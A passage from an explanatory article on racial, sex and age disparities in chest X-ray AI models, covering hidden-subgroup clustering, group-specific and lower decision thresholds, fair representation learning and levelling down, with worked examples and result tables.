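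That loss of power was severe when the comparison held hospital, view and age band fixed. A racial difference in AUROC then had to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests, compared with 0.07 when only hospital was fixed.

The fourth check takes the most work, because somebody has to read the images again or find another test for the disease. Even with new labels for 300 sick patients in each group and a sensitivity of about 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend about 6 percentage points either way. The check also covers only the test labels. If the gap remains, the model may have learned it from faulty training labels. To find out, developers would have to correct those labels and retrain the model.

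### Searching for groups that the records do not name

These checks compare groups already recorded in the data. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a clustering algorithm to look for others. They trained a model on CheXpert Plus to detect an enlarged heart, then grouped similar X-rays using the model's score and features from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and text. This produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 test images. The clustering doesn't need disease labels, but measuring the errors in each group does.

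Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these 15 groups. Across groups defined by recorded attributes, such as sex, race, view and other diseases, it ranged only from 39% to 60%. Among the recorded groups, Black patients differed most from the average, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 89%, compared with 47% and 94% for all patients.

The wider range comes partly from the method. Because the algorithm sorts images by the model's score, it can group high-scoring images together, which automatically gives that group high sensitivity and low specificity. The most extreme group fits this description. The model called nearly everyone in it positive (98% sensitivity, 2% specificity), and Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded characteristic that explained it. Its AUROC was also low, at 0.67, but ranking is harder among images with similar scores.

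A more informative group consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts among them. Another contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggested that the model was relying on the device. The team retrained the model with GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the largest errors, and used membership of the pacemaker cluster as the group label. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so about half a dozen images could account for the improvement.

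To test the algorithm, the team added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to X-rays, mostly those of sick patients. The algorithm separated all four combinations of the two marks without being told about them. Groups in unaltered images are less clear-cut. When the team replaced CLIP with a biomedical network, the performance gaps were about as large, but the groups had different characteristics, and more of them were linked to lung disease. A hospital could use the method to choose which images a specialist should inspect, but the clusters don't establish why the model fails.

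### Matching the correction to the cause

The following table combines the recommendations of Jones, Lotfinia, Bissoto and their colleagues with the evidence from earlier sections.

| Likely cause | Correction | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scores differ between hospitals or views | A threshold for each hospital or view | Leaves differences within a hospital or view |
| Scores differ between patient groups | A lower threshold for everyone, or one for each group | More false alarms, or a need to know the group |
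| The recorded prevalence is misleading | Reweighting the training data | Somebody has to know the right prevalence |
| The model has seen too few patients like these | New images from the group | Little help if the disease is harder to see |
| A device or wire predicts the label | Training data in which it doesn't | Developers have to find it first |
| One group has poorer images or later referral | Better images or new data | Changes in care take time |
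| The labels are wrong more often in one group | New labels for training, validation and test images | Cost, and disease that no reader can see |
| The disease really differs between groups | Ordinary training, perhaps with age or group as an input | Unequal error rates may remain |

Lotter's work on chest X-rays provides some support for using a separate threshold for each view. Bissoto and colleagues suggest taking another image when the view makes a patient's image hard to interpret. If nobody can explain a group's high error rate, they recommend sending its patients to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

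Reweighting can even out a difference in recorded prevalence, such as the 27% in White patients and 16% in Black patients in the effusion example. If every image of a Black patient with an effusion counts 1.94 times, the weighted prevalence is 27% in both groups:

(1.94 × 0.16) / (1.94 × 0.16 + 0.84) = 0.27

The model then has no difference in base rates to learn, and equally suspicious X-rays get the same score. This is the right correction if effusions in Black patients are missing from the records. If the recorded rates are accurate, the correction makes the scores wrong, because a Black patient whose true risk is 34% would get a score of 50%.

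### A separate threshold for each group

The main argument for group-specific thresholds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They showed how to adjust any finished model using only its predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group, without retraining the model or knowing how it works. They also argued that the adjustment gives decision makers more reason to improve the model, because they bear the consequences when it predicts outcomes poorly in a disadvantaged group.

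*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* defines two goals. "Equalized odds" requires both sensitivity and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. "Equal opportunity" requires only one of them to be the same, which for a disease model would naturally be sensitivity. Setting a separate threshold for each group is always enough to achieve equal opportunity, but equalized odds may also require making some decisions at random.

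The group with poorer ranking in the bell-curve example shows why. At a false positive rate of 20%, the model finds 56% of disease in that group and 74% in the reference group. To make both rates equal, the hospital could use the model for two-thirds of the reference group and flag a random 20% of the remaining third. Sensitivity in the reference group would then be

(2/3 × 74%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 56%

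and its false positive rate would still be 20%. The two groups now have the same error rates, but the hospital has missed another 18 of every 100 sick patients in the reference group and found nobody new in the other.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to this. They doubt that making a model worse for one group to achieve equality is ethically desirable. They also point out that, unless some decisions are made at random, equal error rates require the groups' ROC curves to meet at a useful threshold. This objection is weaker for race on chest X-rays, where Glocker and colleagues found curves of similar shape, than for age, where the AUROCs often differ.

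Their objection about small groups applies even when the curves coincide. If a hospital sets a threshold for 80% sensitivity using 50 sick patients, chance alone can leave the true sensitivity 11 points above or below the target. A separate threshold could then widen the gap it was meant to close.

Each added characteristic also multiplies the number of thresholds. The 2021 study divided MIMIC-CXR patients into six racial categories, five age groups, two sexes and three types of insurance, which makes 180 combinations. Native American patients account for only 0.29% of the images with a recorded race, so most combinations that include them would be almost empty.

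Finally, it can be hard to know which threshold applies to a patient, because the same person may not always report the same race. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the method of Hardt and colleagues assumes everyone's group is known and ignores the error from estimating rates on a limited sample. A hospital with incomplete records and small patient groups can't safely do either.

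Group-specific thresholds are therefore most defensible when the groups are large, the records are reliable and the ROC curves are nearly the same. Even then, they treat two patients with the same risk differently if the scores are well calibrated.

### One lower threshold for rare findings

A developer can also choose one threshold per finding with the worst-served group in mind and apply it to every patient, so nobody needs to know a patient's group when using the model. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (July 2026) tests this for rare findings, using one network on VinDr-CXR and another on MIMIC-CXR. The usual threshold for each finding was the one with the highest F1 score. For rare findings, the researchers replaced it with the threshold that gave the highest sensitivity in the worst-served group, provided that at least 5% of positive calls on the validation data were correct.

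The table shows the share of rare findings that the models missed, and how many times they reported one per 100 examinations.

| | VinDr-CXR, usual | VinDr-CXR, new | MIMIC-CXR, usual | MIMIC-CXR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, all patients | 47% | 27% | 87% | 74% |
| Missed, worst sex group | 51% | 16% | 91% | 80% |
| Missed, worst age group | 63% | 13% | 98% | 87% |
| Missed, worst racial group | – | – | 95% | 88% |
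| Missed, worst insurance group | – | – | 90% | 82% |
| Positive calls per 100 examinations | 4.9 | 38.9 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the new, lower thresholds reduced missed findings in every kind of group, but they helped the worst-served patients less than others, so the gaps widened. The worst racial group's rate of missed findings was 8 points above the overall rate with the usual thresholds and 14 points above it with the new ones. The gaps by sex, age and insurance also widened, but by less.

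The VinDr-CXR results look better but are based on very little data. The test set has 56 rare findings, with 3 to 19 examples of each. Only 49% of the images have a usable record of sex and 31% a record of age, which may be why the worst groups appear to do better than patients overall.

The new thresholds also produced many positive calls, about 580 on the 1,500 VinDr-CXR examinations for those 56 findings. Requiring at least 10% of calls to be correct on the validation data, instead of 5%, halved the number of calls and raised the share of missed findings only from 27% to 31%. On MIMIC-CXR, the stricter rule added few calls to the usual number, at 7.1 per 100 examinations, but the model still missed 81% of rare findings. The choice of threshold depends on how many extra images radiologists can review.

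### Removing information about the group

Another common correction trains a network so that nobody can infer the patient's group from its features. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved that this can't improve on an ordinary model's predictions when the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

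1. Suppose the correction is effective, so the ordinary model's features reveal the group and the corrected model's features don't. The proof assumes that a well-trained model keeps only information that helps to predict the label. The group features must therefore have helped in the training data.
2. Suppose the correction is also harmless, so the corrected features predict the test labels as well as the whole image could. The corrected features depend only on the disease features. The group features must therefore add nothing in the test data.
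3. If both datasets have the same distribution, the group features would have to help and not help at the same time, which is impossible.

The correction therefore either removes only what the ordinary model would have discarded anyway or removes something useful. It can help only if the group features predict the label in the training data but not where the hospital will use the model.

The assumption in the first step is idealised. Even networks that had not been trained on X-rays produced features that revealed race, so real models carry information they don't need. But removing unused information adds nothing the best possible model could use, so the practical conclusion still holds.

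However, the proof is about how well a model predicts the label, and a correction can narrow a gap in sensitivity while making predictions worse. In the effusion example, a model that stops using the lower base rate for Black patients finds more of their effusions but also raises more false alarms. A lower threshold for Black patients would have the same effect, but unlike removing the information, it requires knowing the patient's race when using the model.

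Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Jones and colleagues compared ordinary and corrected models on the 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic used in the earlier mislabelling experiment. When the test data resembled the training data, the correction left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups in all 11 combinations.

They then introduced a bias into one group's training data by removing patients, altering images or changing labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. The correction helped that group when its images had been altered and the group was easy to recognise. It did little when patients had been removed or labels changed, and it reduced accuracy when the group was hard to recognise. As in the mislabelling experiment, the type of image may partly explain this. The results also weaken a suggestion in *No Fair Lunch* that removing group information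 may be a suitable correction for unfair differences in prevalence.

Good results in one hospital may not carry over to another, as Yang and colleagues found for several kinds of correction.

### Equality by making one group worse off

A correction can narrow the gap between groups without helping anyone. Suppose a model detects disease in 85% of sick patients in group A and 75% in group B. One correction raises group B's rate to 83%, so the model finds 8 more cases for every 100 sick patients in that group. Another lowers group A's rate to 77%, so the model misses 8 more cases for every 100 sick patients in that group. Both reduce the gap to 2 percentage points.

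Jones and colleagues cite several studies in which fairness methods often reached equality by making results worse for some groups, or for all of them. Researchers call this levelling down. In one of the AEquity experiments, for example, the racial gap for pneumonia narrowed because the model became less accurate for White patients. The incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe is a weak defence of levelling down in medicine, because much of the harm falls on the patients whose disease the model now misses.

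Some developers therefore aim for the best possible result in the worst-served group instead of equal results. Harming other groups does not help meet this goal, but the methods for reaching it are unreliable. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, one such method, GroupDRO, reduced the share of rare findings missed on VinDr-CXR from 67% to 54% compared with ordinary training. On MIMIC-CXR, it raised the share from 86% to 89%, and results got worse for the worst-served group by sex, age, race and insurance.
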